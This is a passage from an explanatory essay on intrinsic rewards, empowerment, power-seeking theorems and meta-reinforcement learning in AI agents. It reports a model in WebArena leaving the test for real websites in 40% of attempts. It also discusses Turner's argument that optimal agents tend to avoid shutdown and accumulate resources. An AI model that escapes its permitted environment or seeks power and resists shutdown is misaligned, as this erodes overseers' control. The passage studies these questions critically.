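The collapse in the last row is about what we would expect when an agent controls the source of the noise. Learning progress did better than disagreement in the noisy version, but this result is less convincing because each method had only five runs and the results varied a lot between them. Without noise, several other bonuses did better than learning progress. Its main advantage is that noise harms it relatively little, which probably matters more outside a simulator, where some noise is nearly always present.

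### The alarm and the display

An agent that ignores noise may still miss the most useful thing it could find out. To study this, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask which policy would earn the most of a given bonus and then check how much that policy learns. They leave aside whether training would find the policy.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or it never rings. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first moment when it could ring, 1/8 to the next, and so on. When the machine starts, the agent has to choose one of two modes, and the choice is permanent:

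- **Inspect.** The machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, but not when. After that, the display stays off.
- **Play.** The machine reports nothing about the alarm. The display stays on, showing a digit that the agent controls with its buttons and a colour that the machine picks at random.

From then on, the agent alternately looks at the display and checks whether the alarm is ringing. It can check the alarm in both modes. It knows exactly how the display works, so it can learn nothing from playing with it.

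Inspecting is better exploration in the sense that an agent that inspected could convincingly fake the records of an agent that played. It could copy down what the alarm did, make up some button presses and toss a coin for each colour. An agent that played could not fake the inspection report, because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent. Any rule for filling in the report would therefore be wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

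Even so, an agent rewarded for surprise should play, however much or little it discounts the future. The opening report carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode, because the inspection report also includes a random colour. After that, the display gives the playing agent 1 bit each time it looks, because the colours are as unpredictable as tosses of the fair coin, and gives the inspecting agent nothing. Remaining ignorant about the alarm also increases the reward. At the first check, the agent that skipped the inspection expects 0.81 bits of surprise on average, compared with 0.5 for the agent that inspected.

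A bonus based on counting has the same result for a slightly different reason. It is largest when observations are spread over many kinds, but an agent that inspects sees almost nothing except a blank display and a silent alarm. Using one natural way of counting, Viteri and colleagues proved that the best policy is to skip the inspection whenever the agent collects its bonus over 64 steps or more. Their formulas imply that over 1,000 steps an agent that inspects can earn at most about 65, while one that plays can earn at least 85.

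They also tested empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. The playing agent can change the digit on the display whenever the display is active, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment at those times, or half a bit per step on average. Inspecting turns the display off and reduces empowerment to zero. An agent rewarded for empowerment should therefore give up the answer about the alarm to keep a digit it can change.

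Information gain favours inspecting, because the report is worth 1 bit immediately and the display is worth nothing. This holds only if the agent discounts the future at least slightly. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to prefer the report, because every policy earns the same total of 2 bits. An agent that keeps playing will either hear the alarm eventually or, after a very long silence, become almost certain that it will never ring.

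Other ways of rewarding a change in beliefs can go wrong too. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. Without discounting, the information gain is 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one. A bonus that instead adds up how far each probability moves, ignoring direction, gives 1.875 for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one, because several small steps add up to a greater distance.

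Rewarding learning progress can also fail. Schmidhuber's later version rewards an agent when an update to its model lets it describe all its past observations more briefly. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with two buttons. One shows an unknown fact about the world, which is either 0 or 1, and the other shows a random 0 or 1. Whichever button the agent presses first, the machine repeats that answer forever. The two records look alike, so measuring only how well they compress cannot reveal which one contains the fact. Under one of the two possible wirings, an agent can earn the maximum reward by pressing the random button. This argument assumes that the compression method has no information about which button is which, and whether the result holds without that assumption is still an open question.

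Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in other small environments for rewards based on the variety of states an agent visits, the variety of paths open to it, and the number of distinguishable skills it learns.

More encouragingly, they also proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them some probability, a policy that explores strictly better always has higher total information gain without discounting. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm, because it could ring at infinitely many different times. They constructed a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. A simplified version did better than a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 small tests. This is fairly weak evidence, since they designed the comparison after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

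The alarm environment is artificial, and the choice at the start is permanent, which makes mistakes unusually serious. The proofs don't show how often bonuses fail in ordinary environments. But agents in real experiments have done much the same thing, by pacing between two rooms or jumping over a skull. They pursued the quantity in the formula after it had stopped being a good proxy for knowledge.

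This makes it risky to predict an AI's behavior from the word "curious". An AI that wanted surprise might find people interesting because they are hard to predict, but a screen full of static is harder to predict and much easier to produce. A random number generator might keep such an AI occupied indefinitely. An AI that wanted information would lose interest in the static, and eventually in anything it had come to understand, so it would have to keep looking for something new.

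## Empowerment as a reward for influence

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what it observes, whereas bonuses for novelty, surprise and learning depend on the observations themselves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted a measure that would suit almost any animal or robot, so that designers wouldn't have to write and adjust a new reward for every task. They noticed that very different creatures seem to look for situations that give them more options. For example, sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, and money does something similar for a person.

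### Lamps and grids

Suppose an agent chooses a sequence of actions at random, carries it out, and looks at the result. The mutual information between the actions A and the final observation O is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

Here H(O) is the average surprise of the observation, in bits, to someone who doesn't know what the agent did, and H(O|A) is the average surprise to someone who does. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce. It therefore depends on the options the agent's situation gives it, whether or not the agent uses them.

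For example, a switch that always controls a lamp gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp matches the switch only three times out of four, empowerment drops to 0.19 bits, and if the lamp flickers at random, empowerment is zero. A television showing static also adds no empowerment, however surprising each frame is.

In a world without randomness the calculation is simple. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a maze in which an agent has five actions, four moves and staying put. Knowing the actions removes all surprise about the result, so H(O|A) is zero. H(O) is highest when every reachable result is equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by picking one action sequence for each result and choosing evenly among them. As the proof in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) confirms, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states. For a single action:

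- In the open, the agent can end up in five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
- In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put. Three cells remain, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.
- In a sealed cell, every action has the same result, and log₂ 1 = 0.

With two actions, the agent in the open can choose from 25 sequences but reach only 13 cells, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would move out of the corner and into the open.

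The original definition counts only influence that the agent can sense. A switch that controls a lamp in another town gives no empowerment to someone who never hears about the lamp. An agent can also gain empowerment by influencing its own observations without affecting much else. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of a text environment with a command that repeats whatever the agent types. Using that command would come close to maximising empowerment. Many later researchers instead count the agent's influence over the state of the world, which seems closer to what we care about.

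### Estimating it in larger worlds

Counting every outcome soon becomes impossible as action sequences get longer. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent in a block world inspired by *Minecraft* chooses from twelve actions each turn, which gives about 15 million billion possible sequences of 15 actions. The agent tries 1,000 of them at random in an exact model of the world and counts the different places where it ends up. It estimates its empowerment as the logarithm of that count, so the estimate can never exceed about 10 bits.

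A second method needs no exact model. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes training a network to guess which action took the agent from one state to the next. The reward for each step is

log₂ q − log₂ π

where q is the probability that the network gives to the action the agent really took, and π is the probability with which the policy chose it. On average this never exceeds the true empowerment. An agent in the open that picks evenly among its five actions, with a network that always guesses correctly, earns the full 2.32 bits. In the corner the same policy earns 1.37 bits on average, less than the available 1.58, because it wastes choices on three actions that have the same result.

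The number of steps also matters. Belikov describes a machine that shows nothing after the first of two button presses and, after the second, shows whether the two presses were different. Neither press alone has any influence, but the pair has 1 bit of influence.

Noise causes a further problem if the agent has to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a noisy grid with traps, where some squares allow only sideways moves and others only moves up and down. An agent that can't check its position soon loses track of which kind of square it is on. The classical measure therefore gives the open part of the grid very little empowerment, and the agent prefers to stay in a safe corridor. An agent that checked its position before each move would have more influence there than this measure indicates.

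### Measurements on language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured a slightly different quantity they call effective empowerment, which is how much an agent's actual choices affect what happens later, averaged over the situations it encounters. They collected records of agents at work and trained networks to distinguish what really happened later from decoys taken from other records. The networks did this with and without information about the agent's action, and the difference between their scores estimates how much the action mattered.

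In two small puzzles where the researchers could also calculate the value directly, the estimates followed it closely. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered performance and cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the agent moves disks between rods.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more task reward on three of the four kinds of site. The rank correlations there were between 0.83 and 0.94, but they come from only four models, all of them now old. Across all the sites together, the correlation was 0.39. In the exceptions, models had influence over what they saw next, but it didn't help them with the task. One model did badly on the Reddit tasks but still scored high on empowerment because it left for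 real websites outside the test in 40% of its attempts. In a simulated shop's customer service, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones by inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with memory of its previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign is an error of the approximation. The estimator produced these scores without any information that logging in was important, which suggests that it could help flag moments when an agent gains access to something.

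These experiments used empowerment only as a measurement. Developers can also make it an AI's objective, whether the influence is the AI's own or someone else's. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) presents a writing assistant for programmers designed to increase its user's empowerment.

### Influence without knowledge

A person can easily have knowledge without influence. A prisoner in a sealed cell with a radio could learn a great deal about the world and affect none of it. It is also possible to have influence without learning anything new. Belikov warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment might become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, even after it knows what each one does. The machine with the alarm and the display poses the same problem.

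The classical definition also ignores whether the agent knows how to use its options. Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right sequence of characters. By the classical measure, that money is nearly as accessible as the money in your bank account. In practice you would need to know what to type, just as GPT-4o needed the password. Effective empowerment does depend on such knowledge, which is probably the main reason an agent that wanted influence would often look for information.

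### Power across many goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power differently in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For them it is roughly the average value that an agent could obtain from its current state, across many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes it as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted return that any policy could get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent can no longer change it. The average is over reward functions, each representing a goal. The factor in front turns a long sum of rewards into something like a reward per step.

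An agent is in a hall with k doors, each leading to a different room. It has to go through one door and then stay in that room forever. If the reward in each room is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power in the hall is the average of the highest reward on offer, which is k/(k + 1).

| Rooms | Empowerment (one step) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
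| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.999 |

Going from 5 rooms to 1,000 more than quadruples empowerment but adds relatively little power, because at least one of five rooms is usually fairly good already. Song and colleagues similarly point out that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

Empowerment and power also differ when choices are further away. Suppose the agent starts in a one-way corridor, ten steps from the hall with 1,000 rooms. It has no choices in those ten steps, so its empowerment over ten steps or fewer is zero. With γ = 0.99, its power is about 0.95, because it will still get to choose a room later. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), likewise objects that empowerment leaves out control that lies further away. The thesis also conjectures that in some environments without randomness, a function of empowerment sets a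 minimum for power, because an agent can at least choose the best state it can reach.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted to show that most goals favour keeping options open. To define "most", they take any set of beliefs about what the rewards might be, reshuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many reshufflings favour each choice.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall that leads to two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places where it could end up. In four of them, the 3 is in one of the rooms, so an agent that cares enough about the long run does best by avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms, this is true of 99% of the arrangements.

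The theorems generalise this. If one state offers all the options of another, possibly under different labels, then at least as many reshufflings give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A second theorem shows that, when two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach otherwise, the action leading to more options is optimal at least as often as the other. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

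The proofs are about optimal policies, and training may not find one. They also count reward functions without establishing how likely training is to produce each one. To address these limits, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument in 2022 to a broader class of decision-makers, and Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that power-seeking can be probable in trained agents as well. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to these extensions too.

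One of these objections is that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that a superintelligent agent may tend to preserve its options but argues that removing human influence could reduce them, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

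Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that entering it is usually optimal. Either this is true of real agents, which gives us an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as a single state because its states are so similar. In the second case, the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker too.

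This criticism of counting seems right to me, but it does less to weaken the ordinary observation that money, access and computing power are useful for many things.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real goals by reshuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Training's selection of goals is likewise far from random. It could still select bad ones, but showing this requires a separate argument about training.

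The theorems only partly support the claim that information and influence help with most tasks. They cover influence but not information, because an optimal policy in their model already takes account of where every action leads. They also don't show how much influence is worth having. An agent repairing a program benefits from permission to edit the right files, but controlling a power station wouldn't help it further. So the theorems don't establish the stronger claim that more information or influence is always better.

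### Cannell and Byrnes on which comes first

If influence and information each help an agent get the other, the agent might need only one as a basic drive. Jacob Cannell, who runs a start-up and blogs about AI and neuroscience, and Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued about this in comments on Steinhardt's *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022).

Byrnes thought the simplest reward function for a powerful AI would contain curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people. It would not need empowerment, because a curious agent that can plan will work out that influence is useful. He wanted the second drive because curiosity alone could settle on anything, such as the colours of pebbles or the endless patterns that a very simple program can generate.

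Cannell replied that the brain's main learning system involves some form of empowerment. He tended to group empowerment with curiosity and accepted that either could lead to the other. But he thought empowerment was the more robust signal for learning how to act and would avoid the problem of endless patterns. It may avoid that problem when an agent can only watch the patterns, but Belikov's switch with many settings suggests that empowerment has similar traps.

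Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* more clearly treats influence as the main goal and curiosity as a subgoal. An untrained agent has to explore because it can't steer towards states that give it control until it knows what its actions do. Cannell concedes that this probably requires a version of empowerment that counts only what the agent could realistically work out how to do. Otherwise, entering a password the agent doesn't know would already count as an option, and learning the password would add nothing to its empowerment.

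Byrnes returned to the subject in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies. His main objection is that infants can't calculate which actions will empower them. He thinks evolution instead gave them simpler drives, such as a fear of heights, that together approximate a drive for empowerment, and that people learn the rest from experience. Byrnes likes having money, for example, because he has used it to get other things he likes. Cannell answered that infants do learn from signals for prediction, information and keeping options open, and that even the desire for social status grows out of these. But he mostly agreed with Byrnes that curiosity is innate.

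Byrnes has the stronger argument about calculation, since even the agent in the block world had to rely on a small random sample of its options. The wider dispute is about the reward signals that evolution built into human brains, and it is hard to resolve with examples of what people want. Outcome training supplies neither kind of reward. Both writers still accept that an agent that plans well can come to seek influence as a means to almost any long-term goal. Such an agent could start looking for passwords without an empowerment drive.

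## Exploration learned from outcomes alone

Information works much like influence here. An agent that wants only task reward will sometimes give up reward to learn something, and in a simple case we can calculate exactly when it will.

### Two levers

A machine has two levers. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The unknown lever has a 0.4 probability of being one that gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it never gives any. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible in T pulls.

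If it stays with the safe lever, it earns 0.6T. Suppose it tries the unknown lever first. With probability 0.4 the lever pays, and the agent keeps pulling it and earns T. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first pull and goes back to the safe lever for the other T − 1. On average it earns

0.4 × T + 0.6 × 0.6(T − 1) = 0.76T − 0.36

| Pulls | Stay safe | Try the unknown lever first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
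| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 | +0.12 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.24 | +1.24 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 75.64 | +15.64 |

Trying the unknown lever loses an average of 0.2 on the first pull, because it yields 0.4 on average and the safe lever yields 0.6. It then gains an average of 0.16 on every later pull, so it is worth trying if the agent has at least three pulls in total. An agent that discounts future rewards and can keep pulling forever should try the unknown lever only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.56, so an agent with γ = 0 never should.

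The first pull gives the agent 0.97 bits of information no matter how many pulls remain. But how much the agent can use that information depends on that number, and with only one pull left, it can't use it at all.

If a second unknown lever with the same odds is added and the first gives a reward of 1, an agent that maximizes only reward will never pull the second, because no lever gives more than 1. Pulling it would still provide 0.97 bits of information, so an agent that valued information enough for its own sake would eventually do so. If the first lever gives nothing, the reward-maximizing agent tries the second as long as at least three pulls remain. It explores only while the expected gain in later reward outweighs the reward it gives up by exploring.

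### Training on many machines

This agent knows the odds and calculates with them. A neural network trained on rewards starts without the odds or a way to calculate with them, but it can learn to behave in much the same way if it trains on many different machines. This is the idea behind meta-reinforcement learning, in which training on many related tasks teaches a policy how to adapt to a new task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the modern version.

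In the lever example, the training program sets up a new machine for each attempt, and the unknown lever pays on 40% of the machines. The policy is a network with a memory, and after each pull it receives its last action and the reward that followed. The program wipes the memory whenever the machine changes. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all T pulls.

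Let q be the probability that the policy tries the unknown lever first. If it plays well after that, its average total is

0.6T + q(0.16T − 0.36)

With ten pulls, the expected total reward rises from 6 to 7.24 as q goes from 0 to 1. An algorithm that increases reward will therefore tend to increase q, even though it has no term for information. If every machine allowed only two pulls, the same algorithm would reduce q. The algorithm averages over thousands of machines instead of calculating the expected reward.

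The variety of machines matters because if the unknown lever gave a reward on all of them, the weights could store that fact and there would be nothing to find out by trying it.

Duan and colleagues let the agent play the same task for several episodes and kept its memory from one episode to the next. Training increases the total reward over the whole series, so a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it improves the later ones. They tested this on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, or arms, that each pay out with a different unknown probability. With ten arms and 100 pulls, a random player earned 49.9, the trained network earned 83.5, and the Gittins index, a method derived from the theory of optimal play, earned 82.8.

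On the hardest problem, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method's performance, which shows that the network was capable of the better strategy but that training it with reinforcement learning had not produced it.

### Paying for an answer

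A good score on a bandit task doesn't prove that an agent gives up reward to gain information, since it may just switch arms after a poor result. Wang and colleagues designed a more revealing test with eleven arms. Nine of the first ten arms give a reward of 1 and the other gives 5, and the position of this good arm changes between episodes. The eleventh arm never gives more than 1, but the size of its reward identifies the good arm. A reward of 0.2, for instance, means that arm 2 is the good one.

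An agent has five pulls. Its first pull earns 1.4 on average from one of the ten ordinary arms, or 0.55 from the eleventh. But reading the code from the eleventh arm lets the agent collect 5 on each of the other four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the ordinary arms one by one would earn an average total of 11.

The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the good arm. Two standard exploration algorithms didn't find this strategy, because they treat the arms as unrelated. The researchers had fixed the network's weights before the test, so the agent must have used its memory to work out which arm was good.

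This is probably the clearest small demonstration that training on task reward can produce an agent that gives up reward for information. It doesn't show whether the agent also likes information, because the code contains nothing new after the first pull, so a curious agent would have stopped there too.

In the bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues helped the training along by adding a term to the objective that favoured random choices, which they gradually reduced to zero. The term favoured these choices whether or not they yielded information, but it made the agent try arms before it had learned any reason to.

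### How close training gets to the calculation

A Bayes-optimal agent does the lever calculation perfectly. It starts with the right probability for each machine it might face, updates those probabilities correctly after each pull, and always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In theory, a policy that fully maximises the meta-reinforcement learning objective behaves exactly like this agent.

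Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close training gets to optimal behaviour in practice. They used four two-armed bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks, all simple enough for them to work out the best possible behaviour. They trained ten networks on each task, and the trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first but much the same by the end.

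Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. To play their simplest bandit perfectly, an agent needs to remember only how many times each arm has and hasn't given a reward. The researchers could translate fairly accurately between these counts and the network's memory, in both directions. This suggests that the networks kept track of something like beliefs about the arms, and weren't just following a fixed routine.

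These tasks lasted only 20 steps, so the result is best read as showing what training can achieve on easy problems. On harder problems, training falls short of the best strategies, as *RL²* had found with 50 arms.

### When exploring doesn't pay yet

One reason for the gap is that information is useful only to an agent that acts on it. Suppose an untrained policy chooses between the two levers at random on every pull. Trying the unknown lever first then loses 0.2 and gains nothing, because the result doesn't affect later pulls. Training therefore steers the policy away from the unknown lever, after which it seldom gets a result it could learn to use.

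The policy has to become fairly reliable at using what it finds before exploring increases its reward. Suppose that on each later pull it chooses the lever that looks better after the first result with probability c. Compared with always pulling the safe lever, it gains an average of 0.52c − 0.36 on each of those pulls. This is negative when c is below about 0.69, so a policy that follows the evidence only two times out of three would do better never to explore, even with a million pulls.

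*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that it could cause leading methods to stay stuck however long they trained, even on some bandit problems. Its remedy was to train two policies, one that explores and one that uses the results.

So training won't necessarily produce an agent that seeks information, even when information would increase its reward. Something has to make the agent try things early on. It might be deliberate randomness, as in the eleven-arm experiment, or habits the agent already had.

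### Three conditions

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to establish what this kind of exploration requires. They proposed three conditions:

- **Recurring structure.** The same task comes up repeatedly, so that what the agent learns early is useful later.
- **Memory.** The agent can keep and use its earlier experience.
- **Long-horizon credit.** Training gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later.

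The lever machine shows why each of these conditions seems necessary. If the agent gets only one pull, it can't use what it learns. If it has no memory, it forgets what it learned before the next pull. If γ = 0, later rewards don't count.

The agent is Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, further trained to estimate the value of each available action. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its reward includes no bonus for novelty or information.

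The experiments used two kinds of task. In the bandit, the agent chooses among three arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. In the gridworld, a version of the game Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal in t steps earns 1/t, so a shorter route earns more. After each episode, there is a 1/n chance that the program switches to a new task, so a task lasts n episodes on average. The agent's memory is its context, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

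Rentschler and Roberts then weakened one condition at a time. In the table, a random player scores 0 and a player who already knows the answer scores 1. The full set-up has n = 30, a memory of 1,024 tokens, and a discount factor of 0.9 between episodes.

| Set-up | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Task lasts 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Task lasts 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
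| Task lasts 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | About the same as the full set-up | 0.408 |

In the full set-up, the bandit agent outperformed Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. Scores fell to about the level of random play when tasks stopped recurring or the memory became too short. The gridworld needed a longer memory because each episode takes up more of the context.

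For the last row, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so the agent's estimates covered only the current episode. In the lever calculation, such an agent never tries anything uncertain, but in the bandit it surprisingly kept exploring and scored about as well as before. In the gridworld it did worse, but still much better than random.

Their explanation is an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling makes a random guess at each arm's reward, based on the evidence so far, and picks the arm with the highest guess. The guesses vary widely for an arm the agent knows little about, so that arm is sometimes picked. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the language model's estimates vary with the details of a long and messy context, much as these guesses do. In support of this, the agent's choices varied a lot from trial to trial at first and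 became more consistent as it gained experience. They acknowledge that they have no theory for the explanation.

If this explanation is right, some of this exploration comes from random error that happens to be useful. The agent tries the uncertain arm because its estimate of that arm's reward happened to come out high. This looks like curiosity, but it isn't even instrumental curiosity, because the agent isn't influenced by the value of what it might learn.

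Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about outcome training in general. The more important is that the agent learned entirely from data that Rentschler and Roberts generated in advance, using a program that chose actions uniformly at random, so the designers supplied the exploration that training needed. Their algorithm, Deep Q-Network, also estimates how much an action would earn if the agent played as well as possible afterwards, so it can learn from a random player's records that an experiment is worth making, even though the random player never used the result. This avoids the chicken-and-egg problem, which an agent learning from its own attempts would have to face. The second feature is that they filled the agent's context with random actions before each test, and these different histories could account for some of the variety in its choices.

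They also judged exploration mainly by total reward, which an agent can increase either by looking for information or by making better use of whatever it comes across. They mapped where the agent spent its time in one gridworld, over ten trials. It spent 85% of its first three episodes on the starting square and the one next to it, partly because it kept walking into walls, although they describe the early episodes as wide exploration. It spent about 9% of its time in holes during those three episodes, and almost none after the seventh. This is good evidence that the agent learned from its mistakes, but weaker evidence that it looked for information.

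### Training language models to ask

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on tasks where it has to find things out. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text-based tasks, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery, and customer service, where the model has to diagnose a problem by asking questions.

The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, usually made 20 attempts at each task, with a setting that made its answers unusually varied. For each task, the researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They trained the model to imitate the successful attempts, and then to prefer them to the worse ones. About 22,500 attempts were enough to raise its average success rate by 47% relative to the original rate and reduce the number of turns it needed.

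What the model learned about gathering information also helped on tasks it hadn't trained on. In PAPRIKA's bandit task, the model gets 20 pulls and then has to name the best arm, and it is scored only on that answer. Training on the other nine groups of tasks raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. Tajwar and colleagues repeated this with other groups, leaving out one at a time. The model improved on the missing group in each case they highlight, though only slightly on the code-breaking game Mastermind.

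PAPRIKA isn't quite outcome training as defined here. It has no intrinsic reward and selects attempts by whether and how quickly they succeed, but the model learns from a fixed collection of attempts instead of adjusting as it acts and receives rewards. Tajwar and colleagues chose this approach to save computing power and expect full reinforcement learning to work better. The method also requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. The model presumably knew from pretraining how to ask a useful question, and PAPRIKA made it do so more often.

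Tajwar and colleagues use "curious" in their title to mean gathering only the information a task requires, and they contrast this with intrinsic motivation, which seeks everything there is to know. Choosing the attempts with the fewest turns also discourages idle questions, so the model they describe has instrumental curiosity.

### Training across several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) presents LaMer, a method closer to pure outcome training. A language model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and it can read this and the record of the failed attempt when it tries again. The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure.

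Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the three attempts separately. LaMer also credits actions in one attempt for success in a later one, multiplying the credit by 0.6 for each step from one attempt to the next. Success earns a reward of 10, so an action in a failed first attempt gets a credit of 6 if the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does, ignoring the smaller discount within attempts. Jiang and colleagues also train the reflections on the reward that follows them.

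The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. It had to push boxes onto targets in Sokoban, uncover a board without hitting mines in MineSweeper, and buy a product that fits a description in Webshop. The results are compared with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which used the same number of attempts in training.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
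|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this from an agent that gives up some early success for information. In MineSweeper, the board stays the same between attempts, so even hitting a mine gives the agent useful information for the next attempt.

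The model trained with LaMer could have done better only because it could read about its earlier failures. To check this, Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the same records and reflections. Its success rate within three attempts rose to 60.4% on MineSweeper and 47.9% on Sokoban, and fell slightly on Webshop, so most of LaMer's advantage remained.

The LaMer paper also presents the variety of the model's attempts as a sign of exploration. Ordinary training made the model repeat itself more, while LaMer preserved more of the model's original variety. This is weaker evidence, because varied attempts aren't necessarily informative. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so there is little hidden information to find, and the improvement there probably came from correcting bad plans.

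The learned behaviour partly carried over to new tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. Models trained with LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

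LaMer's reward depends only on success, which makes it the best example here of a language model learning to explore from outcomes. But its designers set up the training so that gathering information would help the model earn reward. They gave it repeated attempts at an identical task, credited earlier attempts for later successes, and asked it to reflect. Later, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applied a similar arrangement to models that search for answers, and *MAGE* (2026) applied one to games against opponents. Training on single, separate attempts gives a model less incentive to gather information, although information can still help within one long attempt, as when an agent reads a file before repairing a program.

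### Training can also reduce exploration

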